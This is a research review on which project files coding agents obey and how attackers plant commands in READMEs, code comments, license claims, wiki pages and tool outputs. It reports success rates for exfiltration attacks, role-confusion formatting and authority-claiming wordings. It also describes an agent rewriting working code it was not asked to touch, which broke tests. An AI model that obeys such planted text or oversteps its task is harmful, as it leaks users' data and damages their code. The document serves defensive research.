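It is also unclear when models learn to connect wording with authority. Before developers introduced role labels, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into base models to get answers instead of continuations, which worked because the models had learned from dialogues in their pretraining text. Ye suspects that much of models' behavior around roles comes from pretraining and is hard for later training to override. Dong and colleagues found that the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B already carried a strong signal of injected commands, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Pretraining can evidently teach a model to distinguish such commands from the surrounding text, but these results don't show that it teaches the model to obey them.

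Other cues almost certainly come from post-training. In gpt-oss-20b's chat format, reasoning starts immediately after a label, so its first word has no space before it. Ye and colleagues found that the word "The" without a leading space strongly raises the reasoning score, while the same word with a space doesn't. A model is unlikely to learn this from ordinary web text. But the commanding tone of a README is common in pretraining text, so a model could learn to associate it with instructions before post-training.

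## Which project files coding agents follow, and why

In everyday work, a coding agent may know a file's name, its folder and how the agent software labeled it, as well as what the text says. Project files often contradict each other even without an attacker, because developers change the code and forget to update the documentation. Researchers have used such contradictions to find out what agents follow. They tested instruction files, style guides, tool descriptions and code comments, but not licenses, policy pages or READMEs.

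### What the model receives

Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a user message, preceded by an emphatic instruction to follow it. It delivers other files as tool output. A user can also keep a personal CLAUDE.md for all their projects, which goes into the same message before the project's file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles AGENTS.md in much the same way. According to Xu and Wu, it wraps the contents in a tag marked INSTRUCTIONS but leaves out the emphatic instruction.

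An agent that opens a file by its path has its name, but when a user uploads a file to a chat product, the name may never reach the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) uploaded eight types of file to three chat products and asked each assistant to describe what it received.

| Product | Does the model see the file name? | Does it see the file type? | Form of the contents |
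|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Yes, except for PDFs | Yes | Text inside labeled tags |
| ChatGPT | No | No | Plain text, with page markers for PDFs |
| Gemini | Yes | Yes | A structured record, with only the beginning and end of long files |

These descriptions come from the assistants themselves, which can be wrong about their own input, although two separate sessions with each product produced matching descriptions. If these descriptions are right, ChatGPT can recognize an uploaded license only from its text, while Gemini also has the file name. How a file reaches the model can also depend on its type. Claude received Python, Markdown and Word files directly but needed a tool to read spreadsheets and CSV tables. A model that defers less to a table than to a Markdown file may therefore be responding to how the file reached it rather than to the kind of document.

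### An instruction file that contradicts the code

Instruction files go out of date easily. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8 percent of AI configuration files after adding them. They also found that an agent instruction file in the repository of Supabase, a database company, still listed React 18 as the dashboard's version for 13 days after the team had moved it to React 19.

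Suppose a warehouse program used to report its progress with Python's print function, and its CLAUDE.md still has the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()." The team has since switched to logging, which lets developers filter messages by severity. A developer now asks Claude Code for a new feature that needs a status message, but the request doesn't mention messages. The model first receives the line about print in a user message. It then opens inventory.py to see how the program works, and the tool output contains a call to logger.info. The agent has to choose between print and logging for the new status message.

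In one task of this kind, Claude Code wrote print statements even though it had noticed that the existing code used logging, which it mentioned in its final reply.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with such conflicts. Each had three to eight working modules, a set of passing tests, and a feature request that required four or five choices between two conventions. The conflicts covered 16 kinds of convention, such as how to store amounts of money or signal errors. Each kind appeared in both directions, so some projects had print in the file and logging in the code, and others had the reverse. This kept a model's preference for logging from favoring either source.

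Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice under normal conditions and twice with a sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
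|---|---|---|
| Choices matching the instruction file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices matching the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices matching the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that named the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Across both agents, the sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Both agents also reported conflicts in every run that included it.

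Codex CLI's rewrites did the most damage. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files to bring them in line with AGENTS.md. Xu and Wu then restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a set of named values with plain text constants, so the tests could no longer import the original set. Once the sentence was in place, no run rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

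An instruction file that contradicts the code may be out of date, but it may also record a new convention that the team hasn't applied everywhere yet. One of Claude Code's replies listed modules that "still use" logging and other conventions that go against CLAUDE.md, which suggests it assumed the file was newer. If an agent can't tell which source is newer, writing new code to match the file and reporting the conflict is defensible, but rewriting working modules that nobody asked it to touch is much harder to defend.

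### Delivery or the kind of document

Xu and Wu think agents follow the file because of how it is delivered. If so, agents should follow it even after noticing that it conflicts with the code, and Claude Code's replies support this prediction. An instruction that gives the code precedence should also reverse the outcome, and the results for both agents support that.

But a genre prior makes the same predictions. If a model has learned that developers follow files like CLAUDE.md, it may also follow one that it knows conflicts with the code. The remedy doesn't separate the two explanations either, because Xu and Wu put the sentence in another instruction file. That file had the same familiar name and arrived in the same message as the stale line, so the agent would obey it under either explanation. Delivering the same file through tool output would separate them.

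The experiment rules out some simpler explanations. The agents were able to work out the code's conventions, because they followed them when told to. Claude Code's emphatic preamble isn't needed to make an agent follow the file, since Codex CLI omits it and followed the file slightly more often, although it also ran a different model.

Delivery alone explains the results of another experiment less well. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and gave agents existing code that broke either four or all ten of them. The agents followed the written rules on every decision where the file and the code conflicted, in all 39 trials. The trials covered three models in one agent and a second agent with different software.

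Agents load files with certain special names at startup, but STYLE.md isn't one of them, so the agents presumably had to open it. If they did, both the standard and the code reached the model as tool output, and a difference in role can't explain why the agents preferred the standard. But the tasks included an instruction to reread STYLE.md, which may have given the file authority, as a user's request can for a README. This experiment therefore weakens the delivery explanation but doesn't establish that genre is responsible.

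Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether the agents were following the standard or just writing sensible code that happened to agree with it. They swapped the practices, so that the standard required the worse ones and the existing code showed the better ones. The agents still followed the standard. They calculated money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, and recorded times without a time zone.

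The researchers then compared three conditions, with ten trials in each. Agents wrote the better form in 100 percent of decisions when a correct standard agreed with the code, and in none when a stale standard required the worse form. When there was no standard and only the code showed the better form, they wrote it in 33 percent, so a stale standard was worse than none.

Written rules may also prevail because they are explicit. As the 33 percent figure shows, agents often failed to copy a convention that the code only demonstrated, even when nothing contradicted it. A rule states what to do, while an agent has to infer a convention from examples and decide that it applies to the new code. A rule might therefore prevail in any kind of file. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of authority from the effects of this difference in form or the order in which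 the agent read the files. Xu and Wu had no condition without an instruction file, so it is unclear how much of their result came from the file overriding the code and how much from the code having little influence to begin with.

### The same rule in different places

Moving a rule without changing its meaning is a more direct way to measure the effect of its location. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) did this in a pilot experiment for *Harness-IF*, using nine models and four pairs of conflicting style rules. For example, they put one rule of a pair in the project file and the other in a tool description, then swapped them in a separate run. They compared five places: the system prompt, the user's request, project files such as CLAUDE.md, tool descriptions, and descriptions of skills (reusable sets of instructions for particular kinds of work).

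Of the 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. Huang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each place a strength β based on how often its rules prevailed. The probability that a rule in place *i* prevails over a conflicting rule in place *j* is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

| Place | Strength |
|---|---|
| Project file | 0.65 |
| User's request | 0.60 |
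| System prompt | 0.57 |
| Tool description | −0.53 |
| Skill description | −1.29 |

By this formula, a rule in a project file beats one in a tool description about 76 percent of the time, and one in a skill description about 87 percent of the time. It has roughly even odds against the user's request. The first three places are too close to rank.

The tie is a little surprising, because the instruction hierarchy puts the system prompt above the user. It also doesn't fit the idea that models follow whatever they read last, since the user's request came at the end. The pilot doesn't isolate genre, because a project file differs from a tool description in its place in the prompt as well as in its form and purpose. Relevance may matter too, because readers expect a tool description to explain the tool, not to set the style of a whole project. Only six of the nine models individually produced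 this exact order.

A model may readily follow a rule that appears alone but not follow it when another rule conflicts with it. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues gave 12 newer models realistic coding tasks in which each rule appeared in only one place. The models followed rules in skill descriptions 78.6 percent of the time and rules in project files 79.1 percent, although skill descriptions had come last in the pilot. The percentages cover different rules, so they don't show that both places have equal authority.

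Some of that compliance was also coincidence. If a model usually writes short summaries, it will appear to obey a rule requiring them. Huang and colleagues identified many such habits by running tasks without the rule, and labeled others by judgment. All 12 models scored lower on rules that went against their habits than on the full set, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Another language model helped grade most of the answers, and replacing it with a different one changed many verdicts, so the comparison between sets of rules is more reliable than the scores. The pilot didn't depend on a grading model because it used only automatic checks.

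### The layout of an instruction file

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether an agent follows a short instruction file more reliably than a long one, and a rule at the top more reliably than one in the middle, as developers often assume. The study covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instruction file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so coincidence can't explain the agent's compliance when it had the file.

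The table shows the percentage of functions with the comment. Except in the last row, each comparison changed one feature of a standard setup.

| What varied | Settings | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 |
| Position of the rule | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 |
| Number of files | One; one plus AGENTS.md; both plus two in subfolders | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 |
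| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7, 64.1 |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and for the contradicting rule, a further analysis gave evidence that there was no effect. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about six points.

The contradicting rule in AGENTS.md, which told the agent not to put comments like this inside functions, didn't reduce compliance, even though McMillan made sure that Claude Code loaded it. The agent may have given priority to the rule in CLAUDE.md because it was more specific and explained that an auditing system needed the comment. It may also have preferred CLAUDE.md because of its name or because it was the main file. McMillan never swapped the two rules, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

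The task mattered much more than the layout. Compliance was 71.3 percent when the agent built a new analytics page but only 45.1 percent when it reorganized an existing sidebar. The sidebar's original functions lacked the comment, so the agent may have been copying the surrounding code. If so, existing code can sometimes outweigh an instruction file, the opposite of what Xu and Wu found. But this was the only task that mainly changed existing code, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

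Compliance also tended to fall during a session. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6 percent on average. At that rate, 70 percent compliance would fall to about 57 percent after ten more functions. But the decline was steep for the analytics page and absent for a login system, and McMillan noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data.

Mohammadi and colleagues found no such decline. They stated 16 rules once in a project document, then gave the agent up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In seven trials, it followed every rule without rereading the document. The two studies used different rules, tasks and models, any of which could explain the different results. Long sessions may sometimes weaken a document's authority, but evidently they don't always do so.

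### A file's name as a cue to its genre

Other evidence shows that models do learn what a file's name implies about its contents. In *Solution or Skeleton?*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) gave code models the beginning of a Python function, including its docstring, and had them continue it. The same beginning could come from a finished program or from an exercise that leaves the body for a student to write. In an exercise, the natural continuation is a placeholder such as "# Your code here".

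The researchers added a comment at the top of the file giving its path. Changing a single word in the path, for example from "solution" to "starter", raised the share of functions that began with a placeholder by a median of 16.6 percentage points, and the share rose in all 23 models they could compare. The median share was 61.8 percent with longer headers that described the file as an exercise, and 18.2 percent with longer headers that described it as a reference solution. Some of the longer headers contained instructions such as "fill in the functions", but the single-word change contained none, so instructions alone don't explain the effect.

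This behavior fits what models would see in pretraining. In a sample of 10,000 Python files from GitHub, 12.6 percent of functions with docstrings were unfinished when the file contained another unfinished function, compared with 0.4 percent otherwise. When Zhang and colleagues gave models real functions that came after an unfinished one, the median model left 34.5 percent of them unfinished, close to the 34.3 percent in the actual files. The models had probably seen many of these files in training, so memory may partly explain the match.

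An unfinished function earlier in the file made the models more likely to leave blank a function that the original programmers had completed. The rate of this mistake rose from 0.5 to 7.1 percent.

These results show that models use genre to predict what comes next, not that they obey or believe one genre more than another. The effect disappeared when the models received the task in a chat format and could answer freely, so a genre effect in text completion may be absent when the same model works as an assistant. Likewise, a base model's preference for README files wouldn't prove that pretraining explains a finished coding agent's behavior.

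### Comments and docstrings that contradict the code

Code comments are useful for testing epistemic authority because a comment can be false, and running the code can show that it is. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict the output of short programs, then added false statements that didn't change how the programs ran.

Researchers added three kinds of false statement to programs that people had written for a coding website. Misleading comments wrongly described parts of the program, such as a loop or a return statement. Misleading print statements put similar descriptions in text that the program would display. Misleading hints were comments that gave a plausible but false clue to the result. The table shows the models' accuracy on the original programs and how many percentage points it fell after each change. The models had to answer without reasoning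 step by step.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Misleading comments | Misleading print statements | Misleading hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | −18.8 | −15.7 | −17.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.8 | −7.1 | −7.9 | −32.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0 | −34.2 | −33.2 | −12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8 | −28.0 | −23.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.7 | −7.5 | −10.1 | −13.0 |

A model's resistance to one kind of false statement was a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coped fairly well with false descriptions but lost almost half its accuracy when given false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the reverse pattern.

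A model could give a wrong answer because it accepted a misleading comment or because the extra text distracted it, so the falls in accuracy don't show exactly how often the models believed the comments. Adding irrelevant code that contained no false statements also lowered accuracy on these programs, by 3.9 points on average, compared with 16.0 points for misleading comments. Distraction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

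Comments and print statements lowered accuracy by about the same amount, an average of 13.5 and 13.3 points across this set and a second set of simpler programs. Programmers write comments to explain code, while print statements are part of what the program does, so comments should have lowered accuracy more if models relied on them because of their genre. The models seem to have relied on plain-language descriptions wherever they appeared. In support of this, Lam and colleagues also found that replacing meaningful function and variable names with generic ones lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the human-written programs.

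Step-by-step reasoning made the models more resistant but didn't remove the effect. Three models trained for reasoning did better under most of the changes, though they needed two to three times as much text to resolve the contradictions. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown. The task also differs from a coding agent's usual work, because an agent can run the program instead of predicting its output.

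Lam and colleagues put their false statements in comments and print statements, not in docstrings. Zhang and colleagues changed docstrings, but only their format. When they rewrote the examples in docstrings as ordinary sentences, without changing the information, 15 of 23 models left more functions unfinished and 4 left fewer. The format of a docstring can affect how a model continues a file, but this experiment doesn't show whether a model would rely on a docstring over the code below it if the two conflicted.

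## How attackers use trusted kinds of document

An attacker who wants to mislead an agent can choose which document to plant a command in. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists rules files, code comments, READMEs, API documentation and package manifests among the possible carriers. Researchers have compared how well the same command works in READMEs, to-do lists, code and a mixture of data files, but they have hardly tested licenses or policy pages.

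### The same command in different files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, ran the best controlled comparison. They built three groups of tasks: software projects, office work in applications such as Slack and GitHub, and assistant tasks involving email, calendars, banking and travel. These tasks gave an attacker 36 places to plant text. The researchers tested eight agents, changing where the text was planted but not its wording.

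Each software task combined two to five smaller jobs so that the agent would open many files. The attacker had one of seven goals, such as making the agent list every file in the project, and scripts checked whether the agent had carried it out. Guo and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had read the planted text. For five of the goals, the table shows the percentage of these runs in which GPT-5.4 followed the planted instructions. The first two rows are for text planted outside the project's files.

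| Location of the command | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file | Write biased selection code | Add a destructive shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| TODO | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Code files | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
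| Data files | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Attacks with the other two goals, deleting the account file and following instructions from a malicious website, never succeeded from any project file. Averaged over all seven goals, GPT-5.4 followed commands placed in a README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as those placed in a code or data file.

Almost all of this difference comes from the first two goals. Listing a project's files and adding a database function can pass for ordinary project work, and a README or to-do list might well include them. Copying the system's account file is much harder to explain as part of the project, and the README had only a small advantage for that goal. For biased code and the destructive shortcut, code and data files worked about as well as the README or slightly better, although the rates are too low to mean much. In practice, the README seems to have had authority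 mainly over requests that a README could plausibly contain.

Even then, the README had less authority than the user. When the command came at the end of the user's request, GPT-5.4 carried out four of the goals every time. Tool descriptions also reached 100 percent on four goals and did slightly better on average, which is surprising because they usually lost to project files in the pilot for *Harness-IF*. But those project files included instruction files, which agent software loads automatically, whereas GPT-5.4 had to open this README itself. The difference may therefore have more to do with how the text reached the model than with the kind of document it was in.

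When a planted command failed, the agent usually ignored it without refusing. In the assistant tasks, GPT-4o ignored the command in 81.3 percent of failures, explicitly refused in 0.7 percent, and tried but failed to carry it out in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8 percent and refused in 33.2 percent. A model that ignores a command may have recognized the attack without saying so, or it may have treated the text as information that required no action. Either way, a developer who counts only refusals will miss most of the attacks an agent encounters.

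### Other differences between a README and a data file

The software tasks began by asking the agent to get familiar with the project and skim the relevant files, "including any setup, requirements, or documentation". This drew extra attention to the README and may also have given it extra authority. Counting only runs in which the agent read the command corrects only for the extra attention. An agent could reasonably infer that the user wanted it to take the documentation into account, and under OpenAI's Model Spec a user can give a file authority implicitly.

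The files also differed in location. The README and TODO files were at the top level of the project and applied to the whole task, while each code or data file was in the folder for one of the smaller jobs. An agent might therefore take a general command more seriously at the top level, whatever kind of file contains it.

The data files included tables and encrypted text, but also a Markdown information page, a JSON schema and a YAML file that configures a website's deployment. If the agent deferred to the configuration file more than to the tables, the average for data files understates the gap between documentation and plain data. The published average doesn't show the result for the configuration file alone.

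Even with identical wording, a command can be more plausible in one kind of document than in another. Guo and colleagues' standard template presents the command as a personal message from the user. Such a message is odd in any file, but a little less odd in a to-do list than in a table of daily temperatures. A command written as a code comment or a configuration setting might have given a different ranking.

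Some other explanations look weaker. To test whether reading order mattered, Guo and colleagues ran an office task 1,440 times, covering every order in which GPT-5.4 could read its four sources. Attacks succeeded between 3.5 and 6.8 percent of the time at each position, with overlapping confidence intervals. Attacks in longer code and data files tended to succeed less often, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. Documentation also kept its lead when the researchers varied the length of the software tasks, although attacks succeeded about twice as often in tasks with one job (23.8 percent) as in tasks with four or five (10.7 percent).

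### Differences between agents

The table gives each agent's overall success rate for the attacker, in percent, again counting only runs in which the agent read the command.

| Model | Software projects | Office work | Assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 65.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
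| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | Not tested | 43.6 |

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of file. GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models almost never followed the command in a software project, so any preference for READMEs would be hard to detect. In the first two groups of tasks, the Claude models also ran on different software from the others, which could explain part of the difference between models. These low rates are for one fixed text, and a different wording could succeed more often.

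GPT-5.4, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5-mini all followed the command more often in documentation than in code or data. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5 percent of its runs, although its instructions were to skim the documentation, and opened code and data files in 77 to 88 percent. It often followed the command in the README when it read that file, but an attacker would have reached the model far more often through a code file.

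Even a capable model has difficulty predicting which places will work. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose where to plant the command. In the assistant tasks, its first choice succeeded 42 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the kind of place that had worked best in earlier runs. A model's predictions about which documents agents trust therefore can't replace testing.

### Reading a file and obeying it

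An attacker needs the agent both to read the command and to obey it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured the two steps separately:

$$ASR = R \times C$$

*R* is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file, *C* is the share of those sessions in which it carries out the command, and *ASR* is the attack success rate. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to explain 100 open-source projects and planted a command to run a harmless script.

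In the projects with the simplest structure, the agent opened the README in 92.1 percent of sessions and obeyed the command in 47.6 percent of those, or 44.0 percent of all sessions. In the most modular projects, which divide their code among many connected parts, it opened the README in 86.0 percent of sessions and obeyed in 30.6 percent of those, or 26.5 percent of all sessions. The command and its position in the README were the same in both groups, so a README's authority may depend on the project around it. However, the projects also differed in other ways, such as programming language, so modularity may not be the cause.

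The same two steps explain why commands were less effective in deeply nested source files. The attack succeeded in 38 percent of sessions when the source file was two folders down, 24 percent at three folders and 8.5 percent at four. At depths of up to three folders, the agent obeyed about 40 percent of the commands it read, and the success rate fell mainly because the agent opened fewer of the files.

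That 40 percent doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues' low rates for code, because Day and colleagues used a different model and surrounded the commands in source files with text that imitated the model's own chat formatting, which exploits role confusion. They report the highest success rate for AGENTS.md, where the command had no such formatting. OpenCode, the agent software, loads that file automatically, so *R* is always 100 percent and the text arrives with the standing instructions. The comparison between file types therefore can't separate the effect of genre from the effects of delivery and formatting.

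A README can also make a command less convincing. In a test on ten of the projects, when the agent opened the README, it obeyed a plain command in 8 percent of sessions if the command was near the top, 4 percent if it was in the middle and 2 percent if it was near the end. Day and colleagues suggest that by the end the agent has read enough to treat the text as description. With the fake chat formatting, compliance instead rose from 6 percent near the top to 20 percent near the end. Guo and colleagues found little difference by position in software projects, with success rates between 11.1 and 13.0 percent, so putting a command late in a file doesn't reliably weaken it.

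### Setup instructions in README files

READMEs often contain setup commands, and agents that install software need to run them. For *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real READMEs from GitHub and added to the setup or requirements section an instruction that would leak a private file. They gave the altered READMEs to a computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, with access to a terminal, files and the network. An attack counted as a success only if the private data reached an outside server controlled by the researchers. The success rate was as high as 85 percent.

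Kao and colleagues worded the instruction in four ways. A direct command succeeded most often, at least with this model. A claim that company policy required the leak had only moderate success, as did a friendly request on behalf of the team. The agent refused more often when the instruction was a suggestion, and its logs show that it sometimes skipped suggestions as optional.

The requested action also mattered. The agent uploaded the file through an application in six of seven trials but emailed it to someone in only one of seven. These samples are very small, but the difference is large. The agent may have recognized emailing a private file as a risk more readily than uploading it, although both would leak the same data.

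Kao and colleagues argue that agents treat READMEs as trusted guidance. Their results fit this explanation, but they put the instructions only in READMEs and in pages linked from them. They didn't test the same instructions in a data file or a plain text note, so the experiment can't show how much putting them in a README mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is also an old model by late 2026. In a simulation with four other models from the same period, the agent tried in 46 to 79 percent of cases to use a function that would leak data, so the weakness wasn't specific to one developer.

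People didn't notice the planted instructions either. Fifteen participants from a European university each reviewed three altered READMEs, and none identified an instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the 45 reviews they raised no concern about the text, and in 18 they commented only on its language. In the other three they expressed vague unease without finding the instruction. However, Kao and colleagues had asked them to improve the clarity of the documents and hadn't mentioned security. The result suggests that an ordinary documentation review can miss an attack, but not that a security reviewer would.

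Automated screening worked better than Kao and colleagues' conclusion implies, at least when the command was in the README itself. They asked GPT-4o whether each document was safe, and it flagged 90 percent of the altered READMEs and none of the originals. When the instruction was on a linked page, it flagged only 30 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model the vulnerable agent used, flagged 30 percent of the altered READMEs.

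An attacker may not need to request anything that looks harmful if the request resembles what a document normally contains. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes an attacker who edits only a project's documentation and setup files, so that an agent installs a package from the wrong source, under the wrong name or in a vulnerable version. Reviewers often accept such changes because real projects also use alternative package sources. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) considers a similar attack through an instruction file, in which the attacker phrases insecure advice as ordinary engineering conventions.

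### Licenses and policies

The main evidence about licenses is a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. In *Prompts Gone Viral*, Yeung (2025) hid a comment in the README of a project template, claiming that the project's license required every file to include a copy of the comment. When Yeung asked the AI code editor Cursor to create a project from the template, Cursor copied the comment into a new README and added an unwanted line of code to the program. Another agent reading the new files could spread the comment further. Yeung reports that three other coding agents, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied it.

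Yeung attributes part of the effect to coding assistants treating software licensing as important. This is plausible, because real licenses often require people to keep a notice in every copy, and many source files begin with one. A model could easily have learned that license text belongs in new files.

The demonstration can't confirm this explanation. The comment also contained emphatic commands and a false label marking it as the user's request. Yeung attributes some of the effect to the imitation of a user's command and to the hidden formatting. Yeung reports no success rates and no results for a version without the license claim, so the demonstration is best read as a case report. The text was in a README, so the demonstration didn't test whether an agent would obey a separate license file. A controlled test would replace the license claim with a different reason for copying the comment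 and keep everything else the same.

Hidden instructions also appear outside demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70 percent were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. Hidden instructions don't need to look official to human readers, but their wording may still affect the model.

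According to SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*, HiddenLayer claims that formatting a prompt to look like a policy file weakens the safeguards of all the major models.

Guo and colleagues provide some more direct evidence on documents that resemble policies. In their office tasks, one of the places they planted a command was a team wiki page, where a company might keep its procedures. In the experiment that varied the reading order, GPT-5.4 followed the command in 4.1 percent of runs when it was on the wiki page, compared with 6.9 percent for a Slack message, 5.8 percent for a GitHub review comment and 1.4 percent for an issue ticket. The first three rates are too close to rank. They don't suggest that a wiki page has more practical authority than an informal message, although the page was not specifically a policy.

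Policies can also protect an agent. Day and colleagues added a security policy to AGENTS.md that prohibited running scripts or commands found in the project's files. The success rate of the README attack fell from 25.7 to 10.2 percent, and in 17 percent of sessions the agent cited the policy before declining to run the script. The software loads AGENTS.md as instructions, so the same policy on an ordinary page might have had less effect.

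*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examined attacks on models that write compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 57.0 percent of the time when the planted text was in the source document and 73.2 percent when the attacker added it to the prompt. In both places, attempts to falsify content succeeded most often. Attempts to override the model's instructions had the lowest success rate overall, at 47.7 percent. This difference fits the distinction between epistemic and practical authority. However, the study's averages don't compare compliance documents with other genres.

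### Official wording and other wording

An attacker can try to borrow authority through wording alone, for example by claiming that an administrator has approved a command. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, compared four wordings in 20 scenarios with an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The planted text was in the agent's first tool result. The version that claimed authority succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for a plain instruction, 11 for one presented as helpful to the user, and 15 for one that assigned the model a new role.

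The difference between 12 and 5 is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Rashidi estimates that a study would need about 28 trials per wording to detect a difference of that size reliably. Even if the difference is real, official language may not be the cause, because the helpful version did almost as well. The plain instruction was the only version that neither gave a reason nor redefined the model's role, so the model may have responded to being given some justification rather than to authority in particular.

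In 20 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed a command that claimed authority. In 9 of those trials it never called a tool, so it never received the command. In the other 11 it called at least one tool and didn't obey. Counting all 20 as resistance would overstate how well the model handles such commands.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found that claims of official authority can fail where less conspicuous wording succeeds. They told an agent to protect a secret token and asked it to summarize a web page. GPT-4o resisted ten openly worded kinds of attack in all 200 trials. One of these was a fake policy in the page's footer, and another claimed that a newer policy had replaced the agent's rules. Llama 3.1 8B also resisted the footer every time but followed the claim about a newer policy in 45 percent of trials.

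Rahman and Kim then presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement. GPT-4o followed the most effective versions in every trial. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the instruction as part of the task specification. This fits the pattern in READMEs, where commands worked best when they could pass for project work. Unlike an announcement of a new policy, a technical requirement may not draw attention to a conflict with the agent's existing rules.

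Small changes in wording had a large effect, however. Five paraphrases of the same technical requirement had success rates ranging from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of 52 percent. Thirteen new pages that gave other technical reasons for including the token failed in every trial. A result from one example, such as a policy footer that never works or a technical requirement that succeeds, is therefore weak evidence about how well that kind of text works in general.

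The wording of the agent's own policy also mattered. Removing the instruction to protect the token raised the success rate of the technical versions only from 31.9 to 38.1 percent. But a stricter instruction against sending the token in any form reduced the rate to zero, so the model evidently could follow a policy that clearly covered the situation.

These results come from single decisions by older models, and a finished product may behave differently. In 48 trials with the ChatGPT product, the assistant never revealed the token. Rahman and Kim can't tell whether the model, its system prompt or a separate filter was responsible.

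A public competition provides a much larger but less controlled comparison of wordings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 271,588 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal it in its final reply. About 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the success rates for some of the strategies.

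| Strategy | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Forging the model's own reasoning | 4.3 |
| Imitating a system prompt | 3.6 |
| Arguing that the action is justified | 3.5 |
| Claiming that other people approve | 3.5 |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 3.4 |
| Hiding the command in legitimate content | 3.4 |
| Claiming urgency | 3.3 |
| Redefining words so that harmful actions sound harmless | 1.9 |

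Impersonating an authority worked about as well as most other strategies, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of official wording. A language model assigned each attempt four strategy labels on average, so a single attack might impersonate an administrator, claim urgency and imitate a system prompt. The impersonation label also covers posing as either an official figure or an ordinary user. The 50 most active participants made about 88 percent of the attempts, so differences in skill could also affect the rates.

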